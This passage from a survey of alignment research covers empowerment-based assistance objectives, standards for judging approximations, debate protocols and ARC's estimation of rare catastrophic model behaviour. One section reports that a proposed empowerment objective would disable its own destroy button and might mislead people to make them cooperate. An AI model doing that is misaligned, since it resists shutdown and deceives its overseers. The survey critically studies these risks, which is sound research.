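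In one grid, the leader's target was at the end of a narrow corridor, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. With a short horizon, the helper blocked the entrance to keep the leader in the open, where it could reach more cells in a few steps. With a longer horizon, the helper moved aside. Exact empowerment over the same few steps would also rank the corridor below the open room, so the failure came from the short horizon, not from how Franzmeyer and colleagues estimated choice.

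Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the variance proxy in this grid, and the results were less predictable. With the proxy, the helper blocked the corridor at horizons of 3 and 12 steps but not at one step. In another grid, where the helper had to hold a door open, the proxy worked only at 3 steps. They suspect that the proxy did not separate the leader's influence from the helper's own, which would be a fault of the approximation.

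The larger tests used only the entropy of the leader's next action, the measure that takes the least computation. In a foraging game that required two agents to cooperate, the leader did about as well with a partner trained on this entropy as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader less often when its helpers were trained on the entropy than when they were trained on the leader's reward, probably because the entropy gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader.

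### Learned estimates of effective empowerment

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues used neural networks to estimate a person's effective empowerment and rewarded the assistant for raising it. As in EELMA, the method for language model agents, the estimate is the difference between two learned scores, so it is not a bound on the true value.

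This work also connects empowerment with what people want. Let $J$ be the average reward that people with many different goals would earn with the assistant's help, and let $\beta$ measure how reliably they choose good actions. Myers and colleagues prove that, for a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J.$$

High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that people can reach every state and that their goals are spread evenly over all states. In a kitchen, this would mean that people are as likely to want the onion on the floor as in the pot. The guarantee also covers only the average over goals, so a person with one particular goal could receive less than the minimum.

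In the block-moving task, the new method and the variance proxy did about equally well with two blocks. With more blocks, the proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method still helped. The second test used Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the new method, 69 with a random assistant and 5 with the variance proxy. The new method also did best in two other kitchens. A better estimate helped in these games, but no real people took part.

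### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of human empowerment to language models that complete a programmer's code. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well but then includes a choice the programmer did not want. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the predictable parts and stops before the next real decision.

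In their setting, the person's action is the next token $X$. Its effective empowerment is the information it carries about the future text $F$, given the code $c$ written so far. This cannot exceed the entropy of the token:

$$I(X;F\mid c)=H(X\mid c)-H(X\mid F,c)\;\leq\;H(X\mid c).$$

If the next token is easy to predict, meaning its entropy is low, the person's choice of it cannot have much influence, so the assistant can write it instead. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried to increase this entropy, but here it serves as an upper bound on the person's influence.

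Computing the entropy would require knowing how likely the person is to write each possible token. Ellis and colleagues use a pretrained language model $\hat\pi$ instead, and estimate the entropy from the one token that the person actually wrote, as $-\log_2\hat\pi(x\mid c)$. Training then works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Add up the estimates for the tokens that come next, one at a time.
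3. Stop before the total reaches a threshold $\eta$.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly this stretch of code and then stop.

Suppose the model gave the next four tokens probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97% and 50%. The first three tokens carry a total of 0.09 bits, and the fourth raises the total to 1.09 bits. With a threshold of 0.32 bits, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method doesn't require ratings from people or knowledge of what the program is for.

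### What an upper bound can justify

An upper bound on a person's influence is useful for deciding what the assistant should take over. If the most influence a person could have through a token is 0.05 bits, little is lost when the assistant writes it. But a high upper bound does not show that the person has much influence. For example, if a programmer is equally likely to choose any of four names for a variable, the entropy is two bits, even though the name may change nothing else in the program. The method can therefore justify removing unimportant choices, but it does not establish that the remaining choices are important or that the person's empowerment has increased.

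The bound is loose only if the future, $F$, means the text written after the token. In the formal model, accepted code stays in the program, so any later version of the whole program still contains the token. If $F$ is that later version, the second term of the formula is zero and the bound equals the effective empowerment. The variable name then has two bits of effective empowerment, and a more accurate estimate would not make the measure ignore trivial choices.

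A more serious problem is that the estimate from a single token is not an upper bound. Suppose a programmer sorts a list in ascending order 90% of the time and in descending order 10% of the time. The entropy of this choice is 0.47 bits, above the threshold of 0.32. But when the programmer happens to choose ascending order, the estimate is only $\log_2(1/0.9)=0.15$ bits, so the assistant learns to make the choice itself. Averaged over everything the programmer might write, the estimate is at least as high as the entropy, but the method selects the stretches where the estimate is low, including those where it is too low.

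The program would work better if it calculated the entropy of the language model's whole next-token distribution instead of using only the token that came up. This would take little extra computation, because the model already gives a probability for every possible next token. In the sorting example, the program would get 0.47 bits and stop. The entropy would still not be a guaranteed upper bound, because the model can be overconfident about what a particular person will write.

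### The coding experiments

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method, called Empower, with a larger language model in the role of the programmer. The simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the share of 554 programming problems that the simulated programmer solved with each assistant.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best other version |
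|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Some of the other versions learned from the same programs but with a fixed or random number of tokens. Empower beat all of these, which is good evidence that it matters where the assistant stops. The smallest gain, with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer, is within the margin of error. The comparison also doesn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped.

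Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes without help, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
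| Share of participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Share who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. People evidently preferred the assistant that interrupted less, but it is less clear that empowerment was the reason. Its suggestions were about half as long, so there was less to delete, and people deleted more of its text relative to the average length of a suggestion (22%, compared with 16%). They also accepted fewer of its suggestions in total, roughly 17 per person compared with 21. A fairer comparison would have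 been with an assistant trained on the same programs to make suggestions of the same average length. The study does not report whether people solved more problems or finished sooner.

The threshold was also much higher than in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues chose $\eta=4$ after a pilot study, which lets through any stretch of code with an overall probability above one in sixteen. Training can therefore include a choice to which the model gave a probability of only 10%. The users may have liked an assistant that made some decisions for them, which would count against the explanation that it wrote only the obvious code.

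### When exact empowerment would also fail

A couple who have a child will have fewer options for their holidays. Myers and colleagues give this as an example of a choice that lowers empowerment but that an assistant should not obstruct. Calculating empowerment exactly would make the assistant's objection more precise, but the couple would still not want it.

An assistant that ignores goals also can't tell which options matter to a person. Suppose it can keep open either the road to a pharmacy or the road to a bakery, and each road leads to the same number of places. Both choices give the person the same empowerment, whether they need medicine or bread. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* derives a limit of this kind for any substitute for empowerment that stays the same when one swaps which outcome serves which goal.

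Other people can also lose empowerment. If a box must stand in either the user's doorway or a neighbour's, an assistant that counts only the user's empowerment will put it in the neighbour's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often something like this happens. In their five-by-five grids, an assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues its own goals. The bystander counts as disempowered if it has less empowerment over the whole episode than it would with an assistant that acts at random.

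The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
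| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal or stood in a gap that it needed to pass through. One left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user. The rates count any fall in a bystander's empowerment, so an assistant that helped and hindered bystanders equally often would score about 50%. This cannot explain the 96% rate, because those assistants repeatedly froze the bystander when it came near the user.

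The rate of 27% may be low partly because of how the program estimates empowerment. It varies only an agent's first action and then lets everyone move at random for two more steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant had little reason to freeze a bystander because the estimate already allowed for the bystander's random movements. If that is right, a more accurate model of the bystander could give the assistant a reason to freeze it.

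Giving the bystander's empowerment equal weight in the objective reduced the harm. In 110 further layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these and did not change significantly in the others. But the user earned less reward, and the theory of empowerment does not determine how much weight each person should get.

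### A measure of power for many people

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, replace channel capacity with a measure based on the goals people could achieve. The AI system does not guess which goal a person has. It considers a wide range of possible goals $g$, and for each one it uses a model of human behaviour to estimate $C_g$, the probability that the person would achieve it, with later success counting for less. A person's power is then

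$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than one, so reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest two. With that value, someone who can achieve any of four goals for certain has two bits of power, while someone who has a 50% chance of achieving any of eight goals has one bit.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power differs from channel capacity mainly in accounting for people's mistakes. Suppose a person picks the intended item 53% of the time from a menu of 19 options, but only 17% of the time from a menu of 100. In their model, the person has 2.4 bits of power with the short menu and 1.5 with the long one. Their system would offer about 19 options, whereas one that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as it could. Because it accounts for mistakes, their system would also ask for confirmation once before acting if, for example, people give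 the wrong order 10% of the time and delay matters little to them.

For a group of people $h$, the measure is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to those with the least power. With $\xi=1$, two people with two bits each have a combined score of 1, while a person with four bits and a person with none have a score of about −0.09. With $\xi=10$, taking the last bit from one person outweighs any gain to 1,023 others who have one bit each. An earlier version of the measure, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), already included this protection for a person's last bit of power. A further formula combines the group's power over time and over uncertain outcomes.

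This deals with several of the faults of exact empowerment, since bystanders count and an option that nobody can use reliably adds little. But the new objective, even in its exact form, has unwelcome consequences of its own. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the system usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help it gives people. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs made them cooperate better. They argue that such behaviour may not be undesirable, because it happens only when it increases human power as they measure it. This defence works only if their measure is right, which is the point in dispute.

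Heitzig and Potham's results come from proofs about small models, and they leave scalable estimation and experiments to later work. In a small world that always comes to an end, a program can calculate the measure by working backwards from the last step. In a larger world, it would have to estimate how the world works, how people behave and which goals they might have, and Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in these estimates could amount to wishful thinking. As a precaution, their system favours actions with high estimated power but does not always take the highest-rated one. How strongly it should favour them depends on how wrong the estimates are likely to be, which nobody has yet measured.

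## By what standards do alignment researchers judge an approximation?

Alignment researchers judge approximations by at least six standards, and a method can meet one while failing the rest. Leike and Hutter ask that the estimates for an ideal agent converge in the limit. Vanessa Kosoy, who applies learning theory to alignment, wants a bound on regret and an algorithm fast enough to achieve it. Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, has compared its estimates with random sampling using the same amount of computation.

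| Standard | What it certifies | What it leaves open | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence in the limit | The estimates eventually settle on the right answer | How long this takes, and how wrong they are until then | Leike and Hutter |
| Error bound of known direction | The true value lies on one side of the estimate | How far away it lies | Mohamed and Rezende; Ji and colleagues |
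| Regret against a named class | The method does almost as well as the best member of the class | Whether any member does well | Kosoy; Filan and colleagues |
| Agreement with the exact value in small cases | The method works in those cases | Whether it works at the sizes that matter | Mohamed and Rezende; Song and colleagues |
| Expected behaviour in larger cases | The results fit what researchers already believed | Whether the numbers are right | Garg and colleagues; Legg and Veness |
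| Accuracy per unit of computation | The method is worth its cost compared with a rival | Whether either method is accurate enough | ARC |

Researchers often combine several standards. Mohamed and Rezende trained their networks on a lower bound and then compared the results with exact values in small worlds. Legg and Veness had no exact values, so they checked that AIQ ranked simple agents in the order they expected. Convergence in the limit is of little use on its own, because any computable predictor can count as an early stage of some version of Solomonoff induction (Sterkenburg's triviality objection).

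### Why the direction of an error matters

Suppose the owner of a building will let an AI agent run the heating, doors and lifts only if it has at most five bits of influence over them. A tester trains the agent in a range of skills, and a decoder identifies them well enough to give a lower bound of three bits. But the owner doesn't know whether the agent meets the limit, because the training may have missed skills that would raise the total to ten bits.

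An upper bound on the agent's influence could settle the question. For example, if the agent can send only one of 16 commands, at a fixed time, its influence cannot exceed $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, however capable it is.

Showing that a person keeps enough power requires a lower bound. For example, if the claim is that the user of an AI-controlled wheelchair has at least four bits of control over where it goes, an upper bound of ten bits would not support it, because the user could still have no control at all.

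An estimate cannot establish an upper or lower bound if we don't know whether it is too high or too low. For rare failures, sampling does provide an upper bound. If a model handles a million random inputs without a failure, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below three in a million, with 95% confidence. Another method might estimate the rate at one in a billion and be closer to the truth, but it could not replace the sampling bound without a known limit on how far its estimates can fall below the true rate.

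### Is it useful to assume unlimited computing power?

MIRI asks whether one could solve a problem with a computer the size of Jupiter. It wants to learn which concepts a practical system will need, and does not intend anyone to run the resulting algorithms. In support, MIRI points out that DeepMind's founders counted Legg's thesis on universal intelligence among four signs that it was time to start work on general AI.

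MIRI also doubts that good behaviour in tests is enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the capacitors that an engineer would have considered essential. No number of tests on a simulated board without radio waves would have revealed this possibility. MIRI concludes that researchers also have to understand why a search method should produce only acceptable solutions.

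Assuming unlimited computing power can make a problem too easy. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With enough computing power, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each successor would have to be weaker than the last. The simulation avoids the original problem of how an agent can trust a successor whose individual actions it cannot predict. The essay proposes adding an explicit requirement that the agent establish this trust without predicting each action, and then looking for a new solution.

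In the comments on MIRI's 2015 post, Jacob Cannell objected to the whole approach. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where there is no right answer, only approximations that take different amounts of computation. Graphics researchers compare techniques by experiment because the trade-offs are too complex to analyse. He suggested testing safety the same way, on populations of childlike AI systems, long before they became superintelligent.

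Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he did not expect exact solutions either. The expert systems of the 1970s relied on many improvised rules, until Judea Pearl and others found a way to represent uncertain knowledge as a network of probabilities, which made a whole class of those rules unnecessary. Soares thought that AI still lacked tools of this kind. Cannell answered that Pearl's networks had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere else. Later developments have supported Cannell's view of how to build capable systems, but Soares's concern about safety remains unresolved, because researchers still cannot explain most of what large networks do.

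Another commenter argued that assuming unlimited computing power can direct attention to the wrong problem. An agent like AIXI could calculate everything from the most basic level of physics, which raises the question of what happens to its goal of making diamond if that level turns out not to contain carbon atoms. A real agent doesn't have enough computing power to use a single complete model, so it switches between rough and detailed ones and needs a reliable way to translate its goal from one to another. This problem arises only when computing power is limited. That is a good reason to include the limit early, although it doesn't show that researchers can learn nothing from the unlimited version.

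MIRI later changed its methods. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) still described the aim as becoming less confused, but invited people who wanted to work on those confusions with software and experiments. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, have since judged that their alignment research failed. Others, such as the researcher at AIXI Labs, still defend ideals defined without regard to how much computation they require.

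### Efficiency from the start

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) also begins with AIXI, but the first problem it lists is that AIXI ignores how much computation it needs. Limiting the programs, as the Speed Prior does, usually makes an agent computable but still intractable. Efficient algorithms exist for worlds with a small number of fully visible states, but they usually do not favour simpler explanations, and they cannot represent anything as complicated as the real world. They also require that the agent can undo every action. Without this condition, even finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for all cases.

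Kosoy wants a performance guarantee for each environment in a class, not only on average, because an agent that does well on average over many possible universes may do badly in the one that exists. She therefore looks for bounds on regret, which also show how quickly an agent learns.

Such bounds can fail even when every mistake is reversible. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after entering a 20-digit binary password, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. Describing this world takes only about 20 bits more than describing the general rules of the game, and the reward is never more than about 20 steps away. Yet an agent that never repeats a password needs about 524,000 attempts on average. So in general, no agent can guarantee a learning time that grows only polynomially with the complexity of the world and the distances within it.

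An agent with limited computing power can consider only hypotheses that it is able to simulate. The real world is not among them, so low regret against them may mean little. One of Kosoy's responses is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), for example, a hypothesis can allow several outcomes, and the predictor can name more than one. The paper works out how fast the number of mistakes must grow for different classes of hypotheses.

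So far, Kosoy's agenda has produced efficient algorithms only for overly simple worlds, and problems remain open for richer ones. She wrote in 2023 that most of the work still lay ahead. By her standard, a definition without a feasible algorithm does not count as a solution, which makes this gap visible.

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) similarly asks how much communication and computation people and AI agents that already cooperate need to agree on many objectives. He gives both upper and lower bounds. The lower bounds show when no better algorithm could avoid the required communication or computation.

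### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, presents a computable method that meets an exact criterion, for a problem where the usual ideal is uncomputable. The problem is what probability a reasoner should give a mathematical statement, such as the claim that the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7, before anyone has proved or disproved it. Ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the answer follows from the definition of π, but that doesn't help someone who has not calculated the digit.

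Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Every day the market publishes new prices, a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell. Each trader is a program that runs in polynomial time. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

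Suppose the market keeps charging 40 cents for statements of some easily recognised type that always turn out to be true. A trader who buys one share every day makes 60 cents on each, so the total profit grows without limit. To meet the criterion, the market must price such statements closer and closer to a dollar, even those that nobody has proved yet. If a tenth of the digits of π are 7s and no fast program can predict which, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach ten cents.

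The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues give works as follows:

1. Combine the orders of a growing number of traders, with a limit on how much each can lose.
2. Search by brute force for prices at which the combined orders can make almost no profit.
3. Publish those prices, then repeat the next day with more traders and a smaller permitted profit.

The calculation for each day finishes, whereas a program that estimates Solomonoff's predictions has no way to determine when its estimate is close enough to stop. But the search is far too slow for practical use. The criterion also applies only to the infinite sequence of prices as a whole, so it guarantees nothing about the price on any particular day. The market would still meet the criterion if someone replaced the prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers.

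Even so, logical induction let researchers ask whether any feasible rival could exploit a reasoner, instead of comparing the reasoner with perfect knowledge of mathematics, which no program can have. This criterion limits the rivals' computing power but not the method's, and later work on debate and estimation addresses this imbalance.

### Debate when honesty has to be affordable

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. If both debaters argue perfectly, a judge with little time can correctly answer some questions that every known method takes exponential time to answer.

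Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 50 moves from a certain chess position. The debaters can play the game out, and the judge only has to check that each move is legal and see who wins. But to play perfectly, the honest debater may have to search an enormous tree of continuations. If it cannot complete that search, it may lose even though it is right.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the requirement so that both the judge and the honest debater must manage with a feasible amount of computation, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially more. In the simplest case, one debater carries out a computation of a million steps and records each one. The other can repeat the computation and point to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest opponent can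 therefore find an error in a false record, and the judge will reject any accusation against a correct one. The guarantee covers only questions that a feasible step-by-step procedure could answer, although the procedure may include human judgements.

A debater that breaks a claim into smaller claims can hide an error where neither side can find it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime and supports this with a million smaller claims, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the smaller claims is false. But finding a false one could be almost as hard as factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument is wrong but can't point to the mistake.

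*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, changes the rules to prevent this:

1. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims.
2. The other debater, the estimator, gives a probability for each.
3. The prover picks a probability to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues about that smaller claim.

The estimator can now give each of the million ranges a small chance of containing a factor, instead of having to locate the error. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't reliably identify a wrong probability.

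Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not reverse the conclusion. The argument about the 600-digit number is unstable, because a one-in-a-million chance of error in each claim is enough to undermine it. An honest prover may lose if the only available argument for a true claim is unstable. The proof also doesn't show that training will produce debaters that find the winning strategies.

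### Estimates that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic, but sampling is very slow when such events are rare. ARC's 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

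ARC turned this idea into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any type of network $M$, there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}$ that analyses the network's structure, with the help of a short explanation of its weights, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}(c)-\mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\leq\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big].$$

Here $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the network. The estimator may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 10,000 runs, and the estimator has to be as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples. The question is random because the explanation could simply contain the answer to a single fixed question, but it is too short to contain the answers to every possible question.

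The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, and a crude analysis predicts an average output of zero. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation must give $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001. This rule guards against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program. If the network really does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why.

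In 2025, ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how likely a random point is to satisfy many random constraints at once. For random neural networks, it had experiments and a proof sketch. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the full proof. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the results.

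The method calculates how each layer changes the statistics of its signals. For example, suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. The average of 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. In a whole network, the method tracks averages, variances, correlations between neurons, and higher-order statistics that measure how far the signals depart from a bell curve.

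Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error $\varepsilon$, the running time of their best method grows as $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of neurons per layer. The running time of sampling grows as $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers networks that use polynomial functions, and the main experiments use the function in the example above.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center, tests its methods on networks with 256 neurons per layer. The best methods were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The paper reports that the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code.

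These results also show that different standards can favor different methods. Tracking more statistics improved the estimates for wide networks but sometimes made them worse for narrow ones, so researchers who checked only small cases could have rejected the better method. Convergence in the limit would also be a poor test because, according to a comment on *ARC progress update matching sampling*, many of the series behind the method never converge, which becomes a problem for very precise estimates.

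The new standard helped ARC find the method. The general technique dates from 2022, but ARC credits the method's success to details it discovered only after it set out to beat sampling. When Wu and colleagues removed two of these details, the error no longer shrank as the networks grew wider.

For rare events, however, beating sampling on squared error is too easy. If an event has a probability of one in a million, an estimate from 1,000 samples has an average squared error of about $10^{-9}$, while always guessing zero has a squared error of only $10^{-12}$. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure relative error, which compares the error with the probability itself. With about as much compute as 5,695 samples take, their method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. That many samples would almost always miss such an event. This is a strong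 result for random networks, but the error is averaged over networks and the estimate for any one of them could be too high or too low, so the method does not give an upper bound on the danger from a particular model.

Training makes the problem much harder, because it can give importance to statistics that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) tests this with tiny networks that learned to find the second-largest number in a list:

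| Parameters | Length of list | Network's accuracy | Did an estimate from its structure match sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Yes, with far less computation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

An estimate for one network could be right by chance, so ARC slightly alters the weights many times and averages the squared error. ARC also has a stricter test for full understanding of a network, which measures, in bits, how much about the network's success remains surprising. For the ten-parameter network, the total was about 40 bits, mostly from checking that certain numbers were almost equal. This is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that went into training, so ARC considers the network fully understood. ARC has made the 432-parameter network a public challenge.

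The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to handle larger networks by tracking them during training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains why the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no fast analysis reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone hid a network's workings this way, no fast analysis of the finished weights could recover them. According to the essay, ARC does not yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of using structure to improve an estimate.

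In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back to lead the organisation in 2026, thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. But he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

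## Is a closer approximation always a better one?

A closer approximation is usually better, but not always. When a program searches for the plan with the highest score, a scorer with smaller average errors can lead it to a worse plan. Correcting one fault can also make the results worse if another fault had been offsetting it. If the ideal itself is wrong, calculating it more exactly may make the results worse too.

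### Cannell's defence of approximation

Jacob Cannell, who criticised MIRI's approach in 2015, thinks that approximation is nothing to worry about. His 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* proposes that AI should maximise humanity's empowerment. He accepts that exact empowerment is too expensive to compute, but argues that this hardly matters:

1. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. The best plans for very different goals therefore begin in much the same way, which alignment researchers call instrumental convergence.
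2. The further ahead people plan, the better their empowerment can stand in for whatever they actually want.
3. All useful intelligence approximates, and a powerful AI will need a good approximation of its own empowerment whether it is selfish or altruistic.
4. An altruistic AI can apply the same method to other people. An approximation bad enough to break the convergence would hamper a selfish AI just as much, and developers would be less likely to use it.

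Cannell writes the second step as a limit:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\Big)\;\approx\; f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

Here $f$ is a planner that returns the best course of action, $P(w_t)$ is a person's power in the state of the world at time $t$, and $V(w_t)$ is how much the person values that state. The discount $\beta$ approaches one as the person gives more weight to the distant future.

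The fourth step is the weakest. An AI system gets constant feedback on its estimates of its own power, because a plan to open a door, for example, either works or fails. It gets much less feedback on whether a person has become more able to live as they wish, so its estimates of its own power could become very good while its estimates of the person's power stayed poor.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubted that anyone has a robust concept of empowerment to approximate. In a comment on the essay, he asked how one would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, he added that approximations tend to stop matching what they approximate in new environments. Friendship, for instance, usually makes people more powerful, because friends help each other. But a system of automatic contracts might coordinate people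 better than trust does. An AI that was very good at maximising empowerment would find such cases and might remove people's desire for friendship.

Charlie Steiner argued that the process would leave a person, a sadist and a machine that wants only paperclips all wanting power, like rivers that run into one ocean, and that none of them would keep the goals they had wanted it for. Cannell replied that maximising someone's long-term power gives an AI no reason to change that person's long-term goals, though it might make the person more patient.

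Several commenters objected that people want to use their power, and using it often means giving some of it up. Money spent on a meal, for example, can't be spent on anything else. Stephen Zhao concluded that maximising human empowerment is not safe, even if empowerment is carefully defined. He cited the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of landing, and protesters who tie themselves to a tree because they want to commit themselves. Byrnes noted that an AI that always prioritises people's future power will, at any given moment, favour keeping that power over using it.

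Cannell answered that Lunar Lander is too short for the convergence to appear. A pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would have to land safely to keep any options. He also limited his claim to people's long-term wants, and proposed that the AI learn their short-term wants directly, which he expects to be easier. In his notes on Byrnes's essay, he suggested having the AI maximise human empowerment as of a fixed date. If that date is 2048, the AI's objective won't depend on how people use their power in 2049.

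Byrnes agreed that a fixed date would solve this problem. But until 2048 the AI would still have a reason to discourage anything that reduced people's power, such as spending their savings in 2040. The proposal therefore depends heavily on learning what people want in the meantime, and empowerment was attractive because it seemed to make such learning unnecessary.

### What a search does to errors

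Suppose that a program compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its score for each plan is off by random noise drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The program does not systematically overrate any particular plan. But it picks the plan with the highest score, and the highest of 1,000 such scores is too high by about 3.2 units on average. With ten plans the average overestimate is 1.5 units, and with a million it is 4.9.

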